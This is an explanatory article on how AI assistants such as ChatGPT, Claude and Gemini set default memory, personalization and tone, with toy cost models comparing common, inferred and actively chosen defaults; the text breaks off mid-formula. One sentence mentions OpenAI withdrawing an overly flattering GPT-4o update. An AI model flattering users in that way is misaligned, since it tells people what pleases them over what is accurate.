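# Common or Individually Inferred Defaults for AI Assistants: Memory, Personalization and Tone

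## What an assistant's settings are and how their starting values are chosen

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google). Each is a product with settings, built around a large language model, a system that produces text in reply to the text it receives. The settings need values before a new user types anything. A default is the value a setting has until the user changes it.

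One setting controls memory, meaning the information about a user that the assistant keeps from one conversation and uses in later ones. Another controls which personal data the assistant may use beyond the current chat, such as old conversations, stored files or the user's email. The last controls tone, which here includes how warm or formal the answers sound and how long and detailed they are.

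On the first day, an assistant has no way to tell which new users want short answers and which want full explanations. Suppose Ruth and Peter open accounts on the same day and both ask how a heat pump works. Ruth wants a short answer, and Peter wants a full explanation with the reasoning laid out. If the assistant sends them both four paragraphs, Peter is content but Ruth has to skim. Two sentences would be enough for Ruth, but Peter would have to ask again.

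### Common, group and inferred defaults, and active choice

A common default is one starting value for everybody, such as a single answer length, and companies usually mean it to suit the average user or the majority. A group default is one starting value for a whole class of users, such as a country, an age group or a subscription plan. For example, Claude's memory starts on for personal plans and off for Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An inferred default is a starting value for one person, which the system sets by predicting what that person wants. Under active choice, there is no default. The sign-up screen asks Ruth whether she wants short or full answers, and she cannot go on until she picks.

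Marketing researchers classified defaults in much the same way long before today's chatbots. In *Nudge Your Customers Toward Better Choices*, Goldstein, Johnson and colleagues (2008) called common defaults "mass defaults" and divided personalized ones into three kinds. A smart default uses what the company knows about a customer or a segment, as when a web form fills in the country code from the visitor's internet address. A persistent default repeats the customer's past choice, as when an airline assigns an aisle seat to someone who has chosen aisle seats before. An adaptive default updates as the customer makes choices, so a buyer who specifies a powerful engine sees a sporty steering wheel already selected. An assistant's inferred tone has features of all three. It can also become outdated, a weakness that Goldstein and colleagues saw in persistent defaults, as when a hotel keeps offering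 a smoking room to a guest who has quit.

Goldstein and colleagues also point out that a tailored setting is a default only if the customer can opt out of it. If the assistant decided that Ruth likes short answers and gave her no way to get long ones, that would be a rule. They are lukewarm about active choice, which they call "forced choice". It makes sense where no option is obviously best, but people who are new to a product may choose badly or give up because they don't understand the options. Peter, for example, may not know how long he likes his answers until he has read a few.

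### Customization and personalization

A setting can change from its starting value in two ways: the user can change it, which is called customization, or the system can change it for the user based on data about them, which is called personalization. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *I wanted it to feel more personal* and link customization to the user's sense of agency and control.

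In everyday usage, people ignore the distinction between customization and personalization. ChatGPT's tone controls are under a menu heading called "Personalization", although the user chooses all the settings there. When Skjuve and colleagues recruited people who had customized an AI system, they themselves asked whether respondents had "personalized" one in a lasting way, for example through custom instructions. They later dropped 16 people who seemed to have misunderstood what customization was.

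That recruitment also gives a rough idea of how rare lasting customization is. Skjuve and colleagues turned away 858 of the 1,071 people who started the survey because those people could not answer the question with a clear yes. All 1,071 came from a paid online panel in the US and UK and had some experience of conversational AI, so they are not a sample of the general public, and some of the 858 may have changed a smaller setting. Still, the company or the system had probably made the lasting choices for most of the 858.

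### From a chat to a changed answer

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the technical literature, define personalization as the process that gathers a user's preferences and builds them into the system's decisions, so that the same request can lead to different results for different people. In their notation, an assistant without personalization selects its next action $a_t$ (a sentence, a search, a plan) by a policy

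$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the outside situation, including what the user has typed, and $h_t$ is the assistant's internal state. With personalization the policy becomes

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, \hat{p}_u), \qquad \hat{p}_u = p(\mathcal{D}_u).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_u$ is the data the system holds about user $u$, and $\hat{p}_u$ is the system's estimate of what that user prefers. The hat means the value is estimated and can be wrong.

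In a product, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Ruth chats. She gets four paragraphs on heat pumps and types "shorter, please". On other days she never asks a follow-up question after a brief answer. The request is an explicit preference, and the pattern in her behavior is an implicit one. Xu and colleagues note that explicit signals are often highly informative but sparse, which is why systems frequently lean on implicit ones.

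2. The system extracts facts and preferences from what she wrote. It can do this during the conversation or afterwards. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, took notes during the chat and needed strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the later method, in which a background process reads across many conversations and also picks up things the user never asked it to keep.

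3. The system stores the results as a profile, a summary or list of facts and preferences: "owns a house, prefers brief answers". The profile is usually ordinary text, separate from the model itself. Piskala (2026), in *MAPLE*, a proposed design for such systems, favors text because a user can read, correct or delete it, whereas a preference trained into the model's internal weights is hidden from view.

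4. Ruth asks something new. The system picks out the parts of her profile that seem relevant and places them in the model's context, the text that the model processes before it answers. In Piskala's example, an engineer's taste for technical depth matters to a technical question and the engineer's preferred meeting times do not.

5. The model answers, and the answer is different. Ruth gets two sentences where Peter, typing the same words, gets four paragraphs. Whatever they do next is fresh data for the first step.

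The fourth step can be as simple as giving the model text about the user. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized language models affect people over time, the model's written instructions can include a survey of the user and a summary of past conversations. If either is present, the instructions direct the model to tailor its replies to that information. The survey contains what the user stated, while the summary is condensed by a system from the user's chats.

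OpenAI illustrates the last step with two answers to the same request for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a tour of the famous sights and food markets. With memory, it plans the days around wildlife parks, specifies a hotel with strong air conditioning and recommends restaurants that take reservations. The example shows how much of an answer can depend on things the user did not type that day. It is not evidence that memory usually helps, because a company picks showcase examples that flatter its product.

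Mistakes can occur at any step, but they are easiest to illustrate with the second. Piskala describes an engineer who always skips introductions. The system may conclude that introductions annoy her, when she was only short of time. Similarly, Ruth may have asked for a shorter answer because she was reading on a bus. The system would then have mistaken a temporary circumstance for a lasting preference, and she would not find out why her answers had become shorter unless she looked at her profile.

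Tone is still tempting to infer. Xu and colleagues class it as a behavioral preference, which is often stable across tasks, unlike topical preferences such as what someone wants to read about. But one person's preference may still vary between tasks, as when Ruth might want two sentences on heat pumps and two pages on her mortgage.

### Tone menus and written instructions

With a tone menu, the assistant doesn't have to guess Ruth's preferences or collect any data about her beyond her selection. She opens the settings and picks a preset, such as ChatGPT's Efficient, which OpenAI describes as concise and plain. But she can choose only from the options the designers included. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists finer controls that let users turn warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists up or down. None of the four is a control for length, and turning warmth down is not supposed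 to change the length of the answer.

Custom instructions let the user write, in free text, what the assistant should know and how it should respond. OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) suggests including tone and level of detail. Peter could write that he wants the reasoning and the definitions except when he asks for a price, which no menu is likely to offer. But he has to know that the feature exists, work out what he wants and put it into words. The time, effort and attention this takes are the setting's switching cost, and an inferred default would spare him most of it.

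These routes can conflict. OpenAI warns that a saved memory may override or weaken the preset a user selected, for instance when the memory records a preference for serious, professional replies. ChatGPT saves some memories at the user's request and others unprompted, so a user who chose a playful style may get serious replies because of a memory they never asked it to save.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls defaults the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Under this approach, the assistant may adjust its tone and style in response to implicit cues, but it may change its defaults for truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instruction. For example, it may infer that Ruth likes brevity, but not that she wants facts altered to please her.

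OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions beyond their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision adds guidance on using conversations and memories as evidence of what people prefer, and retires much of the detailed guidance on style. Both changes seem to favor inferring each person's preferences over prescribing one style for everyone. There is still a common default for tone, because a trained model always writes in some style, even if nobody has specified it, and a new user who gives no instructions gets that style.

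### Whether memory is on, and what memory infers

Whether memory is on and what the system infers about the user once it is on are separate decisions, but people often treat them as one when arguing about inferred settings.

The system cannot infer the first for a new user, because $\mathcal{D}_u$ is empty on day one and there is no data to estimate $\hat{p}_u$ from. It would have to keep and analyze Ruth's chats to learn from them that she would rather not have them remembered. The switch's starting position therefore has to come from a common default, a group default or an active choice.

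Companies often turn memory on by default. Google did so when it brought Gemini's past-chats setting to Canada, and the setting lets Gemini remember details and preferences that users have shared. Claude's memory is also on by default for personal plans. It keeps communication preferences, among other things, and Anthropic notes that Claude saves them without being asked. If either assistant learns to give Ruth short answers this way, her individually inferred tone depends on a starting value that she shares with millions of people and may never have looked at.

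An assistant with no memory of a new user can still adapt to a request such as "shorter, please", but the adjustment ends with the chat. Other ways to personalize answers from the first day depend on permissions given elsewhere. A new Claude user can import a profile from another assistant, which requires memory to have been on in that assistant. A company with other products may hold plenty of data about the user before the first chat. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes a feature that connects Gemini to Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Here too, the user chooses which apps to connect, and Gemini then determines whether anything in them would help with a given answer.

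Turning memory off also has different effects in different products. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, turning memory off leaves past chats in the user's history, and ChatGPT may form memories from them if the user later turns memory on. With Claude's pause option, conversations held during the pause stay out of memory permanently. A company that stores chat history could in principle study it to predict who would welcome memory, but this is the kind of analysis that the user's switch is supposed to control.

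Common defaults also limit what memory may contain once it is on. Claude does not store sensitive matters such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns on a separate setting, which does not apply to anything said earlier. Claude may infer that Ruth wants short answers, but it may record her diabetes only if she turns on that setting, which is off by default for everyone.

### Whose wishes a common default reflects

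A common default is usually meant to suit the average user, but it may not. When a company launching a product has no data on what people want, Goldstein and colleagues recommend that it guess which setting most customers would accept with the least risk, and risk can outweigh popularity. Their example is a child's car seat with straps that can sit high or low, which the maker ships set for newborns. Most buyers have newborns, and the setting is also safer because loose straps endanger a baby, while tight ones only annoy an older child, and parents notice tight straps sooner than loose ones. Answer length has a similar asymmetry, since a user can see that an answer is too long but may never learn that a short one left out a warning.

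The company's own interest can also influence the default. When Goldstein and colleagues had a European carmaker's customers remove features from a fully equipped car instead of adding them to a bare one, the sale price rose by more than $1,500 with no loss of satisfaction. Memory has commercial value too. For example, OpenAI may use remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user's data setting allows it.

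OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave by default, turned their views into guidelines, and reviewed those internally before changing the Model Spec. The company acknowledges that probably no single set of behaviors will ever suit everyone. A public consultation filtered by staff is a reasonable way to catch bad defaults, but it does not measure what the average user wants.

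Even a correct average could be a poor default. If Ruth's ideal answer is 50 words and Peter's is 450, the mean of 250 suits neither of them. Piskala writes that the average user "doesn't exist". But if nine in ten users are like Peter, full explanations are a sensible common default, and users like Ruth have to change the setting. A company can find out which case it is in by assigning starting values at random and watching who switches, as Goldstein and colleagues suggest. For example, it could send half of all customers plain-text email and the other half formatted email. The same test with answer length would show roughly how many users are like Ruth and how many are like Peter, at least among those who bother to switch.

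## How ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others set memory and tone

By December 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all had memory, but they differed in their default settings for new users and in how easily users could see or undo what the assistant had learned about them.

The table covers personal accounts unless otherwise noted. Its sources are the companies' own pages and, for Gemini's chat history, McNeal's *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (2026).

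| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for a new user | Apparently on, with differences by plan and region; the newest version is off in regulated workspaces | On for personal plans and for members of most organizations created from October 31, 2026; off for members of older organizations | On by default when Google launched it; the chat history it relies on is off by default under the November 2026 settings |
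| Data it can use | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files, connected apps such as Gmail | Past chats, project memory, tasks run in the cloud | Past chats and written instructions; Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube if the user connects them |
| Sensitive topics | Can enter memory if the user mentions them | Off until the user opts in; some items never stored | Can draw on what the user mentioned in chats |
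| What users can see and edit | A partial summary, saved memories, some of the sources behind an answer | A list of all stored topics, as text | A summary sorted by category, where available |
| One chat without memory | Temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Incognito chat, or memory turned off before the first message | Temporary chat, or personalization turned off for that chat |
| Tone | Six presets besides Default, four finer controls, custom instructions | Preferences that Claude saves unprompted or on request | Written instructions, preferences from past chats |

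### Where the memory switch starts

Claude's defaults are the easiest to establish because Anthropic lists them by plan. Memory is on for the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. On Team and Enterprise plans, the default now depends on when the organization was created, so two people in identical jobs can start with opposite settings. When Anthropic announced the current version in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory was off for every member of an organization until that person turned it on. That is still the default in older organizations, but in most organizations created on or after October 31, 2026, memory starts on for each member.

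If a person has turned memory off, it stays off when they join a new organization with the same account. This is what Goldstein and colleagues call a persistent default, because the system repeats the person's own earlier choice. Memory is also off by default in organizations set up to comply with HIPAA, the US law on health data, on Anthropic's government platforms, and in Claude for Teachers. An organization's owner can turn memory off for everyone but can't turn it on for anyone.

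OpenAI's help page explains what ChatGPT does when memory is enabled, but not whether it is enabled by default for new accounts, so the default has to be inferred. The best evidence is from April 2025, when OpenAI extended memory to all past conversations. According to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a launch post that OpenAI later updated, the extension did not apply to users who had already opted out of memory. This suggests that it was on by default for at least some users, since the exclusion would otherwise have been unnecessary. At least one group default for business customers is clear. In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise accounts with a regulated workspace, the newest version of memory is off until an administrator makes it available.

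Gemini's default was clear until November 2026. Google introduced learning from past chats in August 2025, first with one model and in selected countries. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* describes the setting as on by default, and its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* says the same for British users. In Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, a reviewer describes declining Google's newer, broader personalization feature, then discovering in early 2026 that the use of past chats had stayed on under a separate switch.

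On November 17, 2026, McNeal reported new Gemini settings that separate permission to keep a chat history from permission to train Google's models on it. Both are off by default. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its attached Q&A explain that Gemini's memory refers back to the chats in the user's saved activity. If a new user has no saved activity, memory has almost nothing to draw on, even with its own switch on. So Gemini may have moved from remembering by default to not remembering by default without anyone changing the memory switch. The update was due to reach users worldwide over the following weeks, and it is unclear whether history will stay on for people who already had it on.

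The same update extends how long Google keeps chats when history is off. The period was 72 hours in October, and McNeal puts the new one at around two months. A user who never opens the settings would thus get less personalization than before, while Google keeps the unremembered chats longer.

Memory and personalization also vary by region. Google now gives consent as its legal basis for Gemini's memory under EU and UK law, although it had announced the UK version as on by default. In April 2026, Google expanded Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's other Google data, to the rest of the world except European markets, according to Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026).

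Other companies made similar choices when they added memory in 2025. Microsoft let Copilot users opt out. xAI released memory for Grok as a test version that users could switch off, and did not offer it in the EU or the UK. Meta used more sources of data than the others. In the US and Canada, Meta AI could draw on a person's Facebook and Instagram information as well as what the person had told it. In most regions, Meta has also used conversations with the assistant to choose posts and ads since December 2025.

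### How ChatGPT's memory changed between 2024 and 2026

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small share of users in February 2024. In one of the company's examples, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the birthday card. By September 2024 the feature had reached the Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise plans. After feedback from the test, OpenAI added a notice that appeared whenever ChatGPT updated its memory, with a link to everything it had saved.

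These saved memories became outdated. For example, a note that the user was about to travel stayed on the list after the trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a second source, insights drawn from the whole chat history, along with the first version of a background process it calls "dreaming". Free users got a lighter version in June 2025 that gave short-term continuity between conversations, while paying users got a longer-term picture. How much ChatGPT remembered about a person thus depended on their subscription plan, a kind of group default that users could raise only by paying.

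In its first year, dreaming only supplemented the saved list, and OpenAI concedes it was never good enough to work alone. The version that began rolling out in June 2026 is built on dreaming and keeps updating its memories. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", so that a later request for takeout brings up restaurants near home. OpenAI reports that this version outperforms its predecessors on the company's own tests. It went first to Plus and Pro users in the US. A roughly fivefold cut in the computing power needed to serve free users made it practical to extend the system to them.

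The change affects what users can see as well as accuracy. The 2024 version kept a list of separate notes, all of which the user could read. The 2026 version builds a picture of the user from many conversations and shows a summary of it. Only some users can go back to the old list through the memory settings.

### What memory can draw on

ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. It can also use memory in web searches. If Ruth has mentioned that she is vegetarian and asks for a restaurant, ChatGPT may add "vegetarian" to the search query, so her profile affects which pages the model reads as well as how it writes.

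Google treats its own apps differently from past chats. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced that connecting Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search would be off by default. Eligible users saw an invitation, and those who went ahead reached a second screen where they could connect all the apps, some of them or none. The second screen resembles active choice, but the invitation does not, because users can put it off with "Not now". Android Central's reviewer saw the invitation several times on different devices within weeks, and such repeated invitations weaken a default of "off".

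Opting in could also involve other settings. As of March 2026, Google said users had to keep activity on and, to include Photos, had to turn on face grouping and identify their own face. Someone who only wanted to ask Gemini for a license plate number, one of Woodward's examples, would have had to change several settings unrelated to cars.

Woodward argues for connecting the apps on the grounds that Google already holds the data, so the user does not have to send it anywhere new. Android Central's reviewer accepted most of that reasoning but still declined, preferring to give Gemini a fact or a document when a task required it. Another difficulty with the argument is that a company can find new uses for a permission once it has it. In October 2026, *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (Sattelberg, 2026) reported that Google would use data from those apps for ad targeting if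 Personal Intelligence was enabled. Google stated in the same month that it did not use Gemini chats to show ads. Both can be true, since Google's statement covers only chats, but a user could easily read it as ruling out ad targeting based on email and photos.

Woodward acknowledges that an assistant can infer the wrong interests from such data. Hundreds of photos taken at a golf course may lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when the user was there for a son who plays. Woodward also warns of over-personalization, which is the use of stored personal information where it is irrelevant or makes the answer worse. Gemini may do this by connecting unrelated topics.

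### Sensitive topics

The three companies handle information about health, religion, politics and similar matters differently. Claude doesn't store it unless the user opts in. The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice from which the user can turn the setting on. Once the setting is on, Claude shows a notice whenever it saves a sensitive item. Turning the setting off removes the sensitive items already stored. Claude doesn't store government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks it to.

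Anthropic's example shows the drawback of this default. With the sensitive setting on, Claude remembers a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes, but with it off, the user has to mention the allergy in each new chat or risk getting a recipe with wheat. The one-time notice reduces this problem because users see the choice when it matters, rather than in a menu that few people open.

OpenAI seems to have loosened its position on remembering sensitive information. In 2024 the company wrote that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering details such as health unless the user explicitly asked. By late 2026 its help page warned that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and advised people to review their settings or use a temporary chat. The older commitment may still apply in some form, but the current advice leaves users more responsible for keeping such information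 out of memory.

Google is closer to OpenAI here. According to Woodward's announcement, Gemini avoids unprompted assumptions about matters such as health but will discuss them if asked. The October 2026 notice adds that Gemini may use sensitive information from a person's chats to personalize answers when memory is on. So if Ruth mentions her diabetes once to each assistant and hasn't changed any settings, Claude should leave it out of memory, but ChatGPT and Gemini may bring it up again wherever their memory is active.

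### Seeing, correcting and deleting

Claude saves memory as short text files, one for each topic, and adds to them during the chat. The user can open any topic and edit or delete it, and a correction applies to every later conversation. Anthropic says that these files contain everything Claude remembers. A few organizations still use an older version, which summarizes conversations once a day.

ChatGPT's summary is less complete by design. OpenAI states that the summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, as well as those from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Users therefore can't use it to confirm that ChatGPT doesn't have a particular detail about them. A personalized answer may also have a list of sources below it, with links to the chat, file or email that contributed, but this list may also be incomplete.

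Deleting a fact takes more steps than correcting one. Suppose Peter told ChatGPT that he planned to leave his job and has since decided to stay. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up the plan less often but deletes nothing. To remove the fact, Peter has to delete the saved memory, the chat in which he mentioned it and any file that contains it, and disconnect any app where it appears. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

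In *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (2026), Keverenge describes Gemini's newest control, which arrived in November. The control sorts what Gemini has remembered into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and lets the user edit or remove entries and see the history of changes. Before that, a user who wanted to know what Gemini had learned mostly had to ask it or search old conversations.

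The rules for deletion also differ between products. In Gemini, users stop the assistant from drawing on a past chat by deleting it. In Claude, deleting a chat leaves the memories that came from it in place, and the user has to delete those separately. ChatGPT's saved memories work the same way. Someone who moved from Gemini to Claude and kept deleting private chats could leave memories of them behind without knowing it.

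At work, employers hold some of these controls. If an organization's owner turns off Claude's memory, existing entries stay in storage, but members cannot see or delete them until the owner turns it back on. Google's *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* (2026) describes settings, introduced in June 2026, that let administrators decide whether employees can have unsaved chats in Gemini or delete their history.

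### Chatting without memory

Each assistant lets users keep a single conversation out of memory, which can mean that the assistant doesn't use existing memories, doesn't add new ones, or both. A temporary chat in ChatGPT doesn't add to memory unless the user later saves it, which turns it into an ordinary chat that ChatGPT may learn from. Before a temporary chat starts, the user chooses whether it can use existing memories and instructions, and can't change that choice afterward.

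Claude has two options that cover both senses, incognito chats and turning memory off. An incognito chat disappears from the user's history, while a chat with memory turned off stays there, and Claude can still find it when searching past chats from another conversation. Search is a separate setting, on by default for paying users, so if a subscriber pauses memory but leaves search on, Claude can still look up old conversations when asked.

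Gemini's temporary chats do not affect later answers. According to Google's description in March 2026, users could also turn Personal Intelligence off for a single chat, and Gemini would then answer without drawing on past chats or connected apps. But Gemini still saved that chat and could use it to personalize others, and personalization was on again in the next new chat.

All of these are exceptions to a standing rule. Ruth, who might want memory only for recipes, would have to remember to open a special chat every time she asked about anything else. Switching takes little effort for one conversation, but she would have to do it several times a day. Even with memory off, ChatGPT may use limited information for safety in rare, high-risk situations, and OpenAI doesn't give users control over this.

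### Tone presets and finer controls

ChatGPT has the most elaborate menu for tone. Besides Default, the user can choose Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. OpenAI's sample answers for each preset show that they change more than vocabulary. When the question is whether ants farm fungi, the Efficient answer confirms it and names the tribe of ants, while the Cynical answer adds that most humans can't keep a houseplant alive. The preset is not supposed to affect emails, code or other things the user asks ChatGPT to produce.

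OpenAI describes its Default style as clear and neutral, but the sample answer to the ant question begins "Yep—some ants are basically tiny mushroom farmers", which many people would call chatty.

The finer controls, which OpenAI calls characteristics, can each be set to More, Default or Less. Advice on a job interview opens with "You've got this" when warmth is set to More, and with a plain statement about researching the company when it is set to Less. More and Less are relative to Default, which is whatever the current model does, so a user who selected Less warmth last year could get warmer answers today if OpenAI has since changed the model. OpenAI has changed the default before, most visibly with the overly flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

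Claude and Gemini rely more on memory and written instructions. Claude can also save the communication preferences of people other than the user. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude drafts an update for the user's manager, drawing on what it has saved about how the manager likes updates written. This is a finer adjustment than any preset could make, since the right tone depends on the recipient. It also means Claude's memory can hold a profile of someone who has never opened an account. Gemini users can write instructions that stay in effect until deleted, or correct an answer during a chat with a sentence such as "Remember, I prefer window seats".

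### Offers to save a preference, and predicted age

Two features of ChatGPT fall between a common default and an inferred one. The first came with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could offer to update a user's tone settings if it detected the user asking for a certain tone or style. If Ruth keeps typing "shorter, please", the system predicts what she prefers, as it would for an inferred default, but her settings don't change until she agrees.

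The offer deals with two of the problems described earlier. Ruth doesn't need to know that the setting exists, and she can decline if she wanted short answers only because she was on a bus. But the offer interrupts her, and a system that asked about every pattern it noticed would soon be a nuisance. Claude's one-time notice about sensitive topics applies the same idea to memory, but it is triggered by a category of information rather than a guess about the person.

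The second feature is age prediction, which OpenAI began to roll out in January 2026. A model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, based on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. If the model predicts a minor, or if there is too little evidence to tell, ChatGPT applies stricter limits on content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role-play. An adult whom the system has misjudged can restore full access by verifying their age, for example with a selfie.

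ChatGPT infers each person's age group individually, then applies that group's default settings. Mistakes about age are harder to correct than mistakes about tone. If ChatGPT wrongly infers that Peter likes short answers, he can correct it in a sentence, but if it wrongly infers that he is 16, he has to complete an age check, which some adults will find intrusive enough to avoid. OpenAI accepts this drawback because the opposite mistake exposes a child to adult material. Memory is handled separately when a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, since the parent can manage the supported memory controls.

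### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models about defaults

Settings menus cover only part of an assistant's behavior. For the rest, OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should act, and both describe defaults that others may adjust within limits.

OpenAI's Model Spec lets a model infer what style to use, but doesn't let it relax its truthfulness without being asked. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, separates a short list of hard constraints, which no instruction can lift, from behaviors that operators and users can change. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can adjust or restrict the defaults within Anthropic's bounds, and users can adjust them further within the bounds the operator allows. For instance, a user can ask for crude language or harsh feedback. Claude is supposed to be more careful with requests to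 loosen a default than with requests to be more cautious. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect a user's unstated standards, such as staying in the programming language they are already using.

Both companies want their models to infer small matters of style and to wait for instructions on more important ones. Neither document sets whether memory is on by default, so a model could follow its company's guidance and still use a profile the user didn't know existed.

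### What the documentation leaves open

None of these help pages and announcements gives the share of users who have changed a setting, which would help in judging almost every choice described above. If half of Claude's users had opted in to sensitive topics, the default would look poorly chosen. A figure of one in a hundred would be harder to interpret, because the default might suit nearly everyone or nearly everyone might have missed the notice. The companies presumably have these numbers.

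Documentation can also be wrong about the product. Keverenge found Gemini's memory summary working on a free account outside the US, although Google's support page limited it to paying users in the US. On a phone, the summary was missing from the Gemini app but worked in the browser. OpenAI says its characteristics can adjust brevity, among other things, but none of them adjusts brevity. These discrepancies are small, and new features often reach people in an order that the help pages don't match, but the errors occur even in details anyone can check by opening a menu.

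It is much harder to check whether an assistant ignores a fact after the user deletes it. An outsider could tell ChatGPT something distinctive, delete it everywhere OpenAI recommends, and then ask questions to which it would be relevant. If the fact turned up in an answer, the deletion would have failed. But its absence wouldn't prove that the deletion had worked, because ChatGPT might still have the fact stored and not have treated it as relevant. Checking the memory summary wouldn't settle this either, because the summary is incomplete.

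## Models of when an individual default beats a common one

A badly chosen default does more harm when fewer of the users it doesn't suit change it. A user who changes it on the first day loses a minute, while one who never changes it has the wrong setting for as long as they use the product.

Suppose a default gives $m$ users something other than what they want. A share $a$ of these mismatched users switch, at a cost of $k$ each, and the rest put up with the setting and bear a loss of $L$ each. The total loss is

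$$m\,[ak + (1-a)L].$$

An inferred default can lower this total by mismatching fewer people, or raise it if the people it mismatches are less likely to switch.

### A case with 100 users

As an illustration, suppose an assistant has 100 users, of whom 70 want brief answers and 30 want detailed ones. A user whose default is the wrong length loses 10 units of time and annoyance by keeping it, or 4 by switching. If one in ten of these users switches, their average loss is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 units.

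A common default of brief answers is wrong for the 30 users like Peter, at a total cost of 282. If the assistant instead infers what each person wants and is right for 80% of each group, it is wrong for 20 people and the cost falls to 188. At 70% accuracy it is wrong for 30 people, and the cost is the same as with the common default. In general, if users who get the wrong default switch equally often under both designs, inference has the lower cost only when its accuracy exceeds the share of users who want the majority option. If 95 of the 100 users wanted brief answers, inference would have to be right more than 95% of the time, so it helps most when users are evenly split.

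Some users are also worse off, despite the saving of 94. With 80% accuracy, 24 of the 30 users like Peter get the right setting from the start, but 14 of the 70 like Ruth get long answers that they would not have gotten under the common default.

Mismatched users may also be less likely to correct an inferred setting. Everyone gets the same common default, so a friend or a help page can tell Peter where to change it, but he may not realize that an inferred setting exists. If 60% of mismatched users switch under the common default but only 10% under the inferred one, the cost is 192 for the common default and 188 for the inferred one. This nearly eliminates the advantage of inference, and at 79% accuracy inference would have the higher cost.

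Active choice costs 150 if answering the question costs each of the 100 users 1.5. That is the lowest total so far, but it assumes everyone chooses correctly. If five users pick the wrong length and then behave like other mismatched users, the total rises to 197.

| Design | Mismatched users | Share of them who switch | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common default, detailed | 70 | 10% | 658 |
| Common default, brief | 30 | 10% | 282 |
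| Common default, brief, with more switching | 30 | 60% | 192 |
| Inferred default, 70% accurate | 30 | 10% | 282 |
| Inferred default, 80% accurate | 20 | 10% | 188 |
| Active choice at 1.5 per person | 0 | none need to | 150 |

Inference also requires data about people. If each of $n$ users loses $c$ in privacy, the total becomes

$$m\,[ak + (1-a)L] + nc.$$

In the basic case, the common default is better if the privacy harm from an individual default averages more than 0.94 per user, because the total then exceeds the saving of 94. For example, if 90 users don't mind and ten each suffer a harm of 10, the total is 100. In the case where more people switch under the common default, an average harm above 0.04 is enough. Active choice collects a single fact that the user knowingly provides, so its privacy harm is probably small. Anyone who regards privacy as a right will object to adding it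 up with minutes of skimming, and the formula doesn't address that objection.

### Choosing the default that fewest people leave

In 2003 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a rule of thumb of choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of. In the basic case, three people opt out of a brief default and seven opt out of a detailed one, so the rule gives the correct default, which is brief.

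Thaler and Sunstein argued for the rule informally. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020) defended it formally in *Optimal Default Options*, using default workplace pension contributions as their main example. They assume that people's ideal settings vary along a continuous scale, as with answer length, and that the designer wants each person to have their ideal setting. They study what happens as the burden of opting out shrinks toward zero.

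When opting out takes little effort, only people whose ideal is close to the default stay with it. They save that effort but put up with a slightly wrong setting. The loss from the wrong setting grows roughly with the square of its distance from the person's ideal, from zero for someone who wants exactly the default to the equivalent of the full opt-out effort for someone on the verge of leaving. Across everyone who stays, the loss averages a third of that effort. People who stay are therefore better off by two thirds of the effort on average, wherever the default is, so the designer does best by getting as many people as possible to stay.

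The calculation changes if people exaggerate the hassle of switching. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell represent this with a number $\beta$. Someone with $\beta = 1$ weighs hassle and benefit correctly, while someone with $\beta = 1/2$ gives the later benefit only half the weight it deserves. The value of having a person stay is then proportional to

$$\omega = \eta\left(1 - \frac{1}{3\beta}\right),$$

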